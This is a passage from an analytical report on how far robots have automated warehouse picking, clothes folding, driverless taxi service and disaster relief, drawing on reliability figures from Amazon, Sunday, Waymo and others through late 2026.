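A separate version of Vulcan takes items out. From January to March 2025, Amazon's software sent it 6,561 requests that it had already screened for suitability, according to Huxiu. The robot attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of the attempts but only 71.5% of the requests. In most of the other cases, the robot couldn't deal with the bands or find a safe way to grip the item. Stowing allows more choice than picking, as it did in the 2016 competition. The stowing robot can look for a good match among 32 items and dozens of compartments, while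 the picking robot has to get one particular item out of wherever it is.

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that deployments like Vulcan and Stretch are over 99% reliable, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Their review also says that Vulcan calls for human help in "rare cases", but more than a quarter of the screened requests ended without a successful pick. The roboticists may have been counting something else. For example, only 0.24% of stowing attempts damaged anything, so Vulcan was over 99% reliable at leaving goods intact. They may also have had simpler systems in mind, or a later version of Vulcan, since Amazon's figures date from early 2025. Until newer figures appear, 99% is too high an estimate for crowded shelves.

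### Better robots or easier warehouses

Amazon's largest step in warehouse automation was buying Kiva in 2012. Kiva's low robots drive under a shelf, lift it and bring it to a person at a fixed station. The person no longer has to walk between the shelves but still takes out each item, so the robots don't need to grasp products. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, most of which moved things around. Only a few thousand were arms that handled products or parcels, as Huxiu reports. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

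Other companies have rebuilt the warehouse more completely. The British online grocer Ocado stacks totes 21 deep in a grid, and thousands of robots run across the top to fetch them, according to atomsfrontier in *The Box Does Half the Picking*. At the picking station, a worker gets one bin at a time, each containing one type of grocery. In *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026), researchers gave a robot a similar job and tilted the bin by 5 degrees, so the apples or limes stayed against the same wall and the robot didn't need a camera to find the pile.

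Vulcan also depends on its surroundings. The shelf comes to it, lamps light the shelf evenly, and items reach it one at a time with their shortest side upright. Stock records give each item's approximate size and weight. Rivière and Denain add that the robot works in a zone without people.

Engineers can isolate the effect of a better robot only by changing the robot and keeping the building the same. The test of Robin's learned scores met this condition, as did one in which Hudson and colleagues let a learned model choose Vulcan's items and compartments, which raised Vulcan's speed by about 7%. Both gains are modest, but they come from late improvements to systems that already worked. They exclude earlier advances, such as recognising unfamiliar products, without which neither robot would have been much use.

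Some changes to the warehouse have made picking harder for robots. Amazon spreads products almost at random across its shelves, partly so that two stations are less likely to need the same shelf at once. This helps the mobile robots, but it means Vulcan has to handle a different mix of items in every compartment. The compartments have elastic bands only because the shelves move, and failing to open the bands fully was the leading cause of dropped items.

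The relative importance of better robots and regular surroundings therefore differs from task to task. Robots' ability to stack identical cartons comes almost entirely from the regular surroundings. Truck unloading depends much more on better robots, since Stretch works in ordinary trailers, though it helps that most freight already comes in boxes. Vulcan needed both, and measuring how much each contributed would require running the new robot in an old warehouse and an old robot in the new one.

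The redesign has also changed the work that people still do, and its effect on injuries is disputed. InternetUA reports that a coalition of unions, using data from 2017 to 2020, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. Amazon calls such findings flawed and out of date, and says its rate of injuries causing missed work has fallen by 70% since 2019.

### Who deals with the rejected items

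People still handle much of the variation that Vulcan can't. The worker who feeds the stowing robots removes damaged or expired goods and anything the robots shouldn't handle, such as liquids. One worker feeds three robots, which stow 224 items an hour each, or 672 in total. That is about 2.8 times what a person stows by hand, not counting the people who maintain the robots and pick items up off the floor. At the measured rates, each robot drops about ten items an hour.

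If an item doesn't fit but is still in the gripper, the robot returns it to the slots for another attempt. Assuming that each new attempt has the same odds as the first, the share of items that the robot eventually stows correctly is

0.859 / (1 − 0.093) ≈ 94.7%.

Retries raise the success rate from 86% to nearly 95%, but they can't help with items that are already on the floor. Hudson and colleagues hope to reduce the share of unproductive attempts from 9% to about 3%, which would mostly save time.

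A failed pick causes more trouble because a customer is waiting for that item. When the robot can't plan a grasp, the software passes the request to a human station, and a mobile robot carries the whole shelf there, which adds to floor traffic. Amazon's researchers want to screen out more unsuitable requests before the shelf sets off. Stricter screening would raise the robot's success rate, but people would do more of the picking.

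An employee drives the Stretch robot into the truck and starts it. Ideally, it then needs no help until the truck is empty an hour or two later. The interviewee in Robotics 24/7's report admits that this doesn't happen in practice, because some situations are beyond what the robot was designed for. The operator can look after other machines while it runs, but has to stay on site.

### Which picking tasks are closed

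Stacking identical cartons is a closed task in any factory or warehouse that handles long runs of the same carton. Moving uniform totes is also closed, or close to it, in warehouses that use them throughout.

Unloading boxes from trucks is probably closed at large depots where most freight is intact, boxed and under 50 pounds, if the depot accepts an occasional call to the operator. Parcel sorting is nearly as far along. Robin had handled more than 2 billion parcels by 2023, and a missed grasp usually delays sorting by only a few seconds.

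Picking single products from a bin is a closed task only for certain goods. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) gives shoeboxes as an example of the limited range of goods that mobile robots can pick instead of people. A warehouse that sells mostly such goods can automate most of its picking. One with a million products can leave the easy ones to robots, but it needs a way to separate them first and people to pick the rest.

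Stowing and picking in crowded shelves was still an open task according to Amazon's figures from early 2025, even in the buildings best prepared for it. Vulcan started in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany, and Amazon expects to use it more widely in 2027. Such plans can change quickly. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system of several arms that picks, stows and consolidates items in one place. By 25 February 2026 the company was no longer using it, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

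Shops are harder still because their shelves have to suit customers. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a robot stocking supermarket shelves in 70 trials of about ten objects each. The robot handled over 98% of the objects correctly but completed only 87% of the trials without a mistake. It used printed markers to find its position, and in one trial a person had to take over after it lost sight of a marker.

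## Clothes folding, from flat linen to household laundry

Unlike most goods in a warehouse, clothes change shape when a robot picks them up. For years, folding them was a standard example of something robots couldn't do, although machines had been folding hotel sheets for decades. By late 2026, a robot was folding T-shirts and trousers in homes it had never been in.

### Why cloth is hard to handle

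Six numbers describe where a rigid box is, three for its position and three for its orientation. A towel needs far more, because each part can move separately. Even a crude model that follows a grid of 20 by 20 points has 1,200 coordinates (400 × 3), and when the towel is crumpled, a camera can see only some of the points. In *Unfolding the Literature*, a review of research on robots and cloth, Longhini, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that roboticists usually assume objects are rigid, respond to force in known ways and can be described by a few numbers. None of these assumptions holds for cloth.

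How cloth responds to a pull depends on whether it is woven or knitted. Woven fabric, such as denim, is fairly stiff and holds a crease, whereas the knitted fabric of a T-shirt stretches. Friction also varies, so the same tug might straighten one shirt and drag another across the table.

A T-shirt also lands in a different shape each time someone drops it into a basket. In Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, the roboticist David Held attributes the difficulty of folding laundry more to this variety of shapes and the variety of garments than to the fabric itself.

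To fold a towel, a robot has to find its corners, which are often hidden when the towel is crumpled. *A Grasping-centered Analysis for Cloth Manipulation* (Borràs, Alenyà and Torras, 2019) describes several ways to do this. One gripper can lift the towel by any point and let it hang, so that the other can take a corner. The first gripper then lets go and takes a second corner. A gripper can also pinch the edge and slide along it until it reaches a corner. Most of this work needs two hands, and often a table to hold part of the cloth in place. To take one layer from a stack, one gripper pushes the cloth until a crease rises and the other pinches the crease.

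A robot holding two corners of a cloth can still spoil the fold as it lowers them. In an older method called pick and place, the robot plans the whole movement in advance and can't react if the cloth bunches up. A newer program, AdaFold, repeatedly checks the cloth and adjusts the movement. Knowable Magazine describes a 2024 test that compared the two methods at folding a rectangular cloth in half. The score was the area covered by both halves divided by the area covered by at least one, so a perfect fold would score 1. Pick and place scored 0.41 and AdaFold scored 0.83.

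These scores are easier to picture as distances. If the two halves are the same size and one has slid sideways by a fraction x of its width, the score is (1 − x)/(1 + x). On a half-towel 40 cm wide, a score of 0.83 then means an error of about 4 cm, which many people would accept, and a score of 0.41 means about 17 cm, which hardly anyone would.

### Folding flat linen by machine

An industrial laundry avoids most of these difficulties by starting with flat cloth. A worker typically clips two corners of a damp sheet to a feeder, which pulls them apart and spreads the sheet on a conveyor. The conveyor carries it through heated rollers and into a folder. The folder needs little information beyond the sheet's length. If the belt moves at half a metre a second and the sheet takes five seconds to pass a sensor, the sheet is 2.5 metres long, so a blade or a jet of air should make the first fold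 at 1.25 metres. Towel folders work in a similar way once somebody has laid the towel on the belt.

The worker finds two corners of the sheet, so the machine doesn't have to find any. Folding on such a line is a closed task, but pulling one sheet out of a damp tangle is much more open, and people have generally kept doing it. Spindle (2025), a laundry technology company, announced a partnership that September to develop robots for feeding, folding and packaging linen. The partnership probably included folding because a dedicated folding line pays off only at high volume. A small laundry may have too few towels to justify one, even if it has enough to make folding by hand tedious. DYNA Robotics, an American company, sells robot arms for such laundries. According to Planet Laundry, a trade magazine, the arms can also work beside a laundry's existing feeders and folding lines.

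### From twenty minutes a towel to two minutes a shirt

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described a two-armed robot that could fold towels it had never seen. It lifted a towel, turned it in front of its cameras, and combined several views to find the corners. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels, but each towel took more than 20 minutes.

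Abbeel's team eventually cut the time to a minute and a half per towel, according to Henn in *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. That raised the robot's output from about 3 towels an hour to 40. The robot could still get stuck on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out baby suit.

Companies tried to sell folding machines for homes before the technology was ready. Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized Japanese machine, cost $16,000, and its maker filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate appeared several times at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, but never reached customers. Its owner would have had to clip each garment to the machine, much as a laundry worker clips a sheet to a feeder. ifeng's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider, attributes the failure of such products to high costs and poor reliability.

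SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that researchers from Berkeley and Karlsruhe presented in 2022, managed 30 to 40 folds an hour, compared with 3 to 6 for earlier garment-folding systems. It could fling a crumpled garment through the air to spread it out, then smooth and fold it. This took less than two minutes on average and succeeded 93% of the time. The system learned from roughly 4,300 example actions, a small number by the standards of later robot foundation models.

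### Shirts at Physical Intelligence and towels at DYNA

Rivière and Denain's review from February 2026 credits Physical Intelligence with a 95% success rate on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. The company's own paper, *π\*0.6* (2025), shows that the 75% is for button-up shirts, which the researchers considered among the hardest items and used to measure success on varied laundry. The robot trained on 11 types of item, including jeans, socks and underwear, but there is no comparable figure for jeans. It had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it, and 500 seconds for a button-up shirt.

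The paper also includes a much narrower test, in which the robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt that always started flat, with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. It did better than with button-up shirts, despite the stricter standard, because the starting state hardly varied.

In a more open test, the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π\*0.6* (2025) presents this as an uninterrupted run lasting hours. It gives no success rate, so the run is better evidence of the robot's endurance than of its folding quality. Folding was also slow. Rivière and Denain estimate that Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

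DYNA worked on simpler items and aimed for long periods without help. In its best-known test, two arms took napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. The company announced a 99.4% success rate without human help, at 60% of human speed (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025). *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute for each napkin, which seems slow even for four careful folds. The comparison may therefore overstate the robot's relative speed.

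DYNA's commercial results are more impressive. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients through Monster Laundry, a laundromat business in Sacramento. They say 99% were accepted as good enough, so roughly 2,000 would have needed another fold. The robots run for up to 16 hours a day, according to the German technology outlet heise. At about 2,200 towels a day, one robot would have had to fold nearly 140 an hour. That is four times the napkin rate, so either towels were much quicker to fold or several robots shared the work.

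DYNA also trained a later model to fold shirts of different fabrics and sizes, at about 40 an hour. Figure's humanoid, which cost about $130,000, could fold towels too, but took about five times as long as a person.

Clothes still needed more human help than towels did. Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics, a maker of home robots, tested a folding robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners. It ran on its own 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). It needed help the other 8% of the time, or nearly five minutes an hour, so one remote operator could look after at most 12 such robots.

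### Folding in unfamiliar homes

In July 2026 an American company called Sunday published much stronger results for household clothes. Its mobile robot, Memo, folded garments on beds and other surfaces in homes that were not in its training data. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) succeeded. The clothes started in baskets, in piles on the bed or on the ground, and the robot had no additional training for any of the homes.

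| Garment | Attempts | Success rate | Median time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts | 312 | 99.0% | 135 seconds |
| Shorts | 98 | 100% | 74 seconds |
| Thick long-sleeved tops | 85 | 100% | 142 seconds |
| Trousers | 85 | 98.8% | 124 seconds |
| Thin long-sleeved tops | 79 | 100% | 164 seconds |
| Leggings | 54 | 96.3% | 136 seconds |
| Polo shirts | 46 | 100% | 139 seconds |
| Blouses | 19 | 94.7% | 133 seconds |
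| Sleeveless tops | 7 | 100% | 112 seconds |

Some of these samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Seven perfect folds are compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%, so the 100% success rate for sleeveless tops is very weak evidence of reliability. The evidence for T-shirts is much stronger.

Sunday tested transfer separately by giving otherwise similar models different amounts of broad pretraining. The model with none succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions but only 14% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The model with all the pretraining succeeded in all 50 attempts under each set of conditions. This is unusually direct evidence that folding can be a nearly closed task in one room and a very open one in the next for the same robot hardware, and that pretraining can remove most of the difference.

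The company set its grading rules in advance, had a second person review each grade and published the videos, but it also chose the garments and trained the graders. The graders rated the neatness of each completed fold out of five stars, taking off one for each of four flaws, such as edges more than two inches (5 cm) out of line. About 98% of the completed folds got at least four stars.

The four flaws did not include folding a garment inside out, so a T-shirt with its seams showing could apparently have received full marks. Sunday says it was still teaching the robot skills such as turning trousers inside out, and had not yet tested these skills to the same standard. Sunday also excluded socks, bras and underwear, because people usually pair, sort or hang them rather than fold them.

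Sunday then lent Memo to families. The results came out on 4 December 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that the robot folded 1,860 items in 121 sessions across 20 homes over several weeks. No hardware broke, and the robot worked without remote control 99.8% of the time.

If the items took as long on average as they had in July (2 minutes 19 seconds), the robot spent about 72 hours folding, and people controlled it for less than nine minutes of that. The 99.8% is a large improvement on the dry cleaner's 92%, although the two companies may count help differently. A robot can also fold a shirt badly without anyone taking over, so the 99.8% isn't a success rate. The families came from a waiting list for the trial, and they may be more forgiving than people who have paid for a robot.

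Households could already order other folding robots. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave opened preorders for its Isaac 1 in July 2026 at $7,999 or $449 a month, and that Neo, a two-legged robot from 1X, was priced at $20,000. Both companies planned to begin deliveries later that year. ifeng noted in August that some of the new robots took several minutes per item and could fail on unfamiliar types of clothing. A family that folded 200 items a month would pay about $2.25 an item for Isaac on the monthly plan, so Weave also wants it to make beds and tidy rooms.

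### A hotel's towels and a family's basket

A laundry that serves hotels may handle thousands of towels in a few sizes. A family's basket contains fewer items but many more types, such as children's clothes, hooded tops and fitted sheets, whose elastic corners make them awkward even for people. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a study of household folding, gives a rough idea of the difference. It used 21.9 hours of robot recordings for shirts and 3.0 for towels. Shirts may have needed more data because they have sleeves, a collar and two layers that can slide apart, though there may have been other reasons for collecting more.

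Most towels can be folded with either side out, but clothes often come out of the wash inside out, sometimes with only one sleeve or leg turned. To fix this, a robot has to reach inside the garment, grip the far end and pull it through while keeping hold of the rest. This is a very different skill from folding. People could turn their clothes the right way round before washing them, but few will want a robot that requires this extra chore.

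Napkins in DYNA's test started in a stack, so the robot did not need to find one in a heap. A person could stack towels the same way for a whole shift. Laundry at home can be tangled, with a sock inside a trouser leg or a bra strap caught on a button. Sunday's tests covered crumpled piles and clothes on the floor, which were among the biggest gaps in earlier results. The job is easier if someone brings the basket to the robot, because the robot doesn't have to cross a room full of furniture, pets and children.

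Speed is the only requirement that is clearly easier to meet in a home than in a commercial laundry. Memo's average session in the autumn trial involved about 15 items, which would take 36 minutes at the July speed. A person could probably fold them in five or ten minutes. The difference matters little if the family is out, but a laundry with 2,000 towels to fold would need several robots or many hours.

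Bad folds also matter less at home. The roboticist Ayanna Howard says in ifeng's report that dropping a garment usually doesn't damage it, which makes folding a fairly safe way to test robots in houses. A commercial laundry has to refold rejected towels at its own expense and may lose a client if too many badly folded ones reach them. Delicate clothes are the exception at home, since pulling a loose thread on a silk blouse can damage it permanently.

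Folding a family's laundry is a more open task than folding a hotel's towels because the items and the way they arrive vary more, but a family can accept a slower robot and a lower success rate. Both differences affect how closed the task is.

### How far folding is closed

Folding flat sheets is a closed task on an industrial line, as long as a person or machine feeds them in. Folding commercial towels and napkins with robot arms is a closed task in laundries that accept about one bad fold in a hundred. Feeding a mixed tangle of damp linen remains a more open task.

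Sunday's July results are good enough to estimate coverage for household clothes. If the required success rate is 95%, Memo met it for every type of clothing except blouses, which made up 2.4% of the attempts, so its coverage was 97.6%. At 99%, trousers and leggings also fail, and coverage falls to 80%. At 99.5%, T-shirts fail too, and coverage falls to 40%. The two higher requirements are probably stricter than most families need, and their coverage estimates are uncertain because the samples are small.

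But these percentages describe only the clothes Sunday tested. If 20 of the 50 items in a family's basket are socks, bras and underwear, and the robot leaves those to the family, its coverage at the 95% requirement falls from about 98% to 59%. The family may still be glad that the robot folds most of the bulky items, but somebody has to sort through the basket and pair the socks.

Folding ordinary tops, shorts and trousers is therefore probably closed for Memo in many homes, if the family accepts an occasional inside-out shirt. Folding everything in the basket is still open, both for Memo and for most other robots. In *ReCal-VLA* (2026), published in November, a two-armed robot folded a T-shirt that a person had placed in front of it. It succeeded in 58% of trials at first, and in about 85% after further training. That month, other researchers were still building tests for flattening and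 folding garments, including *ClothDojo* (2026).

Progress on folding is also weak evidence of progress on other housework. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Benjie Holson argued that basic folding suits current training methods unusually well, so a robot that can fold may be poor at other chores. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, and robots completed his household challenges sooner than he expected, but his warning still looks sensible. Hart (2026) reported in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* that Figure's latest model completed 56% of its tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It made beds successfully 67% of the time, far below Memo's rate for folding, even though both jobs involve cloth.

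Besides folding, laundry involves sorting the clothes, choosing a programme, moving wet washing to a dryer or a line, and putting everything away. In 2026, the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz reported that no robot could yet do the whole process reliably. The maker of Taku, a robot that ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) covered in October, says the robot can load washing machines as well as fold towels, so companies are starting to connect the steps.

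A convincing test of household folding would give the robot everything a family washes, including socks, fitted sheets and clothes that are inside out. Someone other than the manufacturer would choose the homes and count the failures, the items the robot rejected and the times a person took over. The most useful measure might be how many items the family refolded. A tester would need around 300 successes in a row to show, with about 95% confidence, that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of items of one type. Twelve types would require 3,600 items, roughly twice as many as Memo handled in the autumn. The items would have to come from many homes, because folding 300 T-shirts in one home would mostly repeat the same few shirts.

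## Driving and delivery in open surroundings

More variation in a robot's surroundings does not always make its task harder to automate. A city street, where vans double-park, cyclists ride the wrong way and roadworks appear overnight, varies far more than a basket of laundry. Yet driverless taxis carry passengers around American cities every day, while most household robots are still in laboratories or small trials.

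### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove.

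By November Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, serving only a bounded area in each (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars and covers 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, compared with 100 cars and 130 square kilometres in Dallas (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). These areas can grow quickly. In late October Waymo was adding about 650 square kilometres (nearly 250 square miles) in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

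The best independent safety evidence comes from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the reduction in crashes with injuries at 81%.

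Waymo has to report even minor bumps, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes. Human drivers would have had about 203 (50 × 4.06), so the researchers would have had to miss about 139 crashes to erase the difference. The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. At the four-city average, human drivers would have had roughly two reportable crashes over that distance, so a single crash could reverse the result.

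Waymo's own figures are newer and cover 271 million miles. The company counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the difference is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the results depend on the method. Deaths are still too rare to compare. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance.

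Crash counts can mislead as the fleet grows. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell. The safety comparisons also omit freeways, which is an important gap. IIHS excluded them because Waymo did not yet offer driverless rides on them, and Waymo likewise compares its cars with people driving on ordinary streets.

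### Limits, maps and remote help

Operating limits are the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a robot may work. They let a company start with the situations its cars handle best and add others later. Waymo opened its Dallas service to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes driverless testing on the city's freeways as the final step before offering those routes to passengers.

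Maps remove some of the remaining variation. Waymo records the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights of an area in detail before it starts service there. A car can then find its position by matching its sensor readings to the map, which also gives the location of each traffic light before the light comes into view. The map can't include a delivery van that parked five minutes ago, so the car still has to detect and avoid anything that moves or has changed.

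When a car can't work out what to do, it can send a question and its camera images to a person. Waymo's remote staff might tell the car that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car still drives itself. This takes much less of a person's time than teleoperation, so one person should be able to look after many more cars.

Remote help can break down when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions while requests for confirmation piled up. Crash statistics don't measure this dependence on people, because a car can wait five minutes for an answer without crashing.

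A self-driving car's last resort is to stop. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, classify Waymo's system as Level 4, which means that a car within its operating limits must reach a safe state if something goes wrong, without relying on a passenger to take over. On a quiet street, it can usually do that by pulling over.

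Removing the driver also leaves some work other than driving undone. A human driver would probably wake a passenger who fell asleep, for example. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door.

### Why moving tolerates more error than gripping

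Rivière and Denain's comparison between crossing a room and reaching for a glass also applies to the street. A typical American lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car with its mirrors about 2.1, which leaves 80 centimetres on each side. A gripper that opens to 8.5 centimetres has 7.5 millimetres to spare on each side of a 7-centimetre glass. The car has about a hundred times as much room for error. If both are 10 centimetres off, the car is still well inside its lane, but the gripper has missed the glass or knocked it over.

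A car can also correct a small error before it matters. It measures its position many times a second, and if it drifts left, it steers slightly right. A gripper that touches a glass in the wrong place, however, has already pushed it. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot has no contact forces to manage if it only has to move, and that simulations of movement match reality more reliably. Developers can therefore test many more traffic situations on a computer than they could stage on a road.

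Driving also requires few kinds of movement, mostly changes in direction and speed, whereas the hand that Google DeepMind's model controls has 22 degrees of freedom. A robot would need a different grip to pick up a sofa, a ladder or a dog, but a driver who finds any of them in the lane can usually brake or go around it.

Driving is still hard because a car has to predict what other people will do, and hitting a pedestrian can't be undone. There is room for small errors in the car's position, but much less for errors in predicting who is about to step off the kerb.

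### Pavements, mines and the seabed

Other robots that mainly move have gone into commercial use. Wheeled robots have delivered food for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and Just Eat has used four-legged ones in the United Kingdom, according to Rivière and Denain. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 km/h and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Drones avoid most obstacles by flying over them, but drone delivery was still in a pilot phase in early 2026. All these services were limited to small zones.

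Driverless trucks carry ore and rock in remote mines. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of them, and they work continuously with little human oversight. A mine is dusty and its roads change as the digging moves, but the owner decides who may enter and can fit every other vehicle with a tracker. The trucks therefore get little practice with road users such as children on bicycles.

Underwater robots inspect pipes and cables where the water is murky and satellite positioning doesn't work. One of them, Hydrus, costs $45,000, while competing machines cost over $1 million. It can dive to 300 metres and film for two hours. Its top speed is 1.5 knots (2.8 km/h), so it can't make headway against a stronger current. Repairing a leaking pipe would be harder than inspecting it, because the robot would have to hold itself steady while it gripped and turned something.

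In each of these jobs, somebody else usually does the handling. Taxi passengers open the doors and load their own suitcases. Restaurant staff put the food into the delivery robot and the customer takes it out. A separate machine, usually operated by a person, fills the mine truck. The robots can work in such varied places partly because they only have to move from one place to another.

### Construction zones on the freeway

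On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Californian freeways. The company stopped its freeway service that month and began to restart it in July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). In November, three of its cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them.

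The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas.

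Later that month the company recalled its cars for a software update. The recall covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In both situations, the car has to disregard the usual rules of the road because somebody has temporarily replaced them. Recognising that the rules have changed is harder than acting on the change, since the car only has to stay out of the closed lane or wait for a signal.

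### Restricted surroundings or cheap errors?

Companies have closed part of the task for driverless taxis by restricting where and when the cars drive, but this can explain only part of how the taxis manage. The freeway ban fits this explanation well, since California removed a set of roads from the operating limits and rides on ordinary streets continued. Yet the streets inside the limits are still full of people whose behaviour isn't standardised, and roadworks can appear there overnight. Waymo reports its largest safety advantage for pedestrians and cyclists, who are among the least predictable parts of the traffic. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands.

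Another explanation is that openness matters less when errors are cheap to correct. A taxi that is unsure can slow down, look again and ask for help, and the passenger merely arrives late. This accounts for much of the difference between driving and picking up a glass, but it depends heavily on the road. With braking at a steady 5 m/s², a car needs a distance of

v² / (2 × 5)

to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. That is about 18 metres at 30 miles an hour and 84 metres at 65. Once it has stopped, a car in a freeway lane is itself a danger to the traffic behind it.

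Stopping can be harmful on city streets too. Texas began to require licences and emergency response plans for driverless fleets after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A minute's delay that barely affects a passenger might seriously harm a patient in an ambulance.

The construction zone failures show a weakness in both explanations. The cars had permission to drive on those roads, so the operating limits didn't prevent the failure. Stopping before the cones and asking for help would have caused fairly little disruption, but a car can only do that if it detects that something is wrong. The DMV was right not to treat the error as minor just because nobody was hurt, since the next car could have reached a worker before anyone corrected it.

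The cars seem to succeed on ordinary streets more because their mistakes are easy to correct than because the companies restrict where they drive. The restrictions let the companies avoid many of the places where mistakes are hard to correct. Neither would be enough without software that recognises most of what happens on a street. Researchers could measure the relative importance of the two by running the same cars outside their usual areas and counting how often they requested help, stopped in a bad place or made a mistake without detecting it.

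A robot's surroundings can be open even when the action it has to take is simple. Variation in the surroundings, like variation in objects, matters only if it changes what the robot should do or makes the right action harder to recognise or carry out. For example, a driverless taxi may have to act differently at two rows of cones that differ by a single gap, even if it can treat all parked cars alike. A closed task is therefore better defined as one in which the robot reliably recognises and carries out an acceptable action in the situations that arise within its stated operating limits.

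By this definition, driving on ordinary streets in Waymo's established areas is probably closed, or nearly so, for a city that accepts remote help and an occasional blocked junction. Freeway driving was still an open task for the same cars in November 2026, even though freeways normally have no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Any claim about coverage must also include the operating limits, because a taxi service that turns down every trip outside its area may still leave most of a region's driving to people.

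## Disaster relief and other work that remains open

A rescue team has to work wherever a building has collapsed, whereas a taxi company can keep its cars off roads they handle badly. The rubble is unmapped and may shift while the team is on it. Robots first took part in a disaster response at the World Trade Center in 2001, according to Texas A&M University (2021). Twenty-five years later, robots do much of the visual inspection at disaster sites, but people still do nearly all of the lifting, cutting and first aid.

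### What robots do at a disaster site

Disaster relief consists of tasks that differ greatly in openness.

| Task | What robots did in 2025 and 2026 | Who controlled them |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying damage | Drones photographed and mapped large areas | Software on planned routes, with a pilot watching |
| Searching for people | Drones searched open ground, and a few small devices searched rubble | Mostly a person |
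| Entering damaged buildings | Drones and ground robots looked inside | Mostly a person, with some automatic flight |
| Clearing rubble | Remote-controlled machines worked where people couldn't | A person |
| Freeing and treating people | Almost nothing | – |
| Shutting valves | Automatic valves closed themselves, but robots rarely turned ordinary ones | Fixed automation, or a person |

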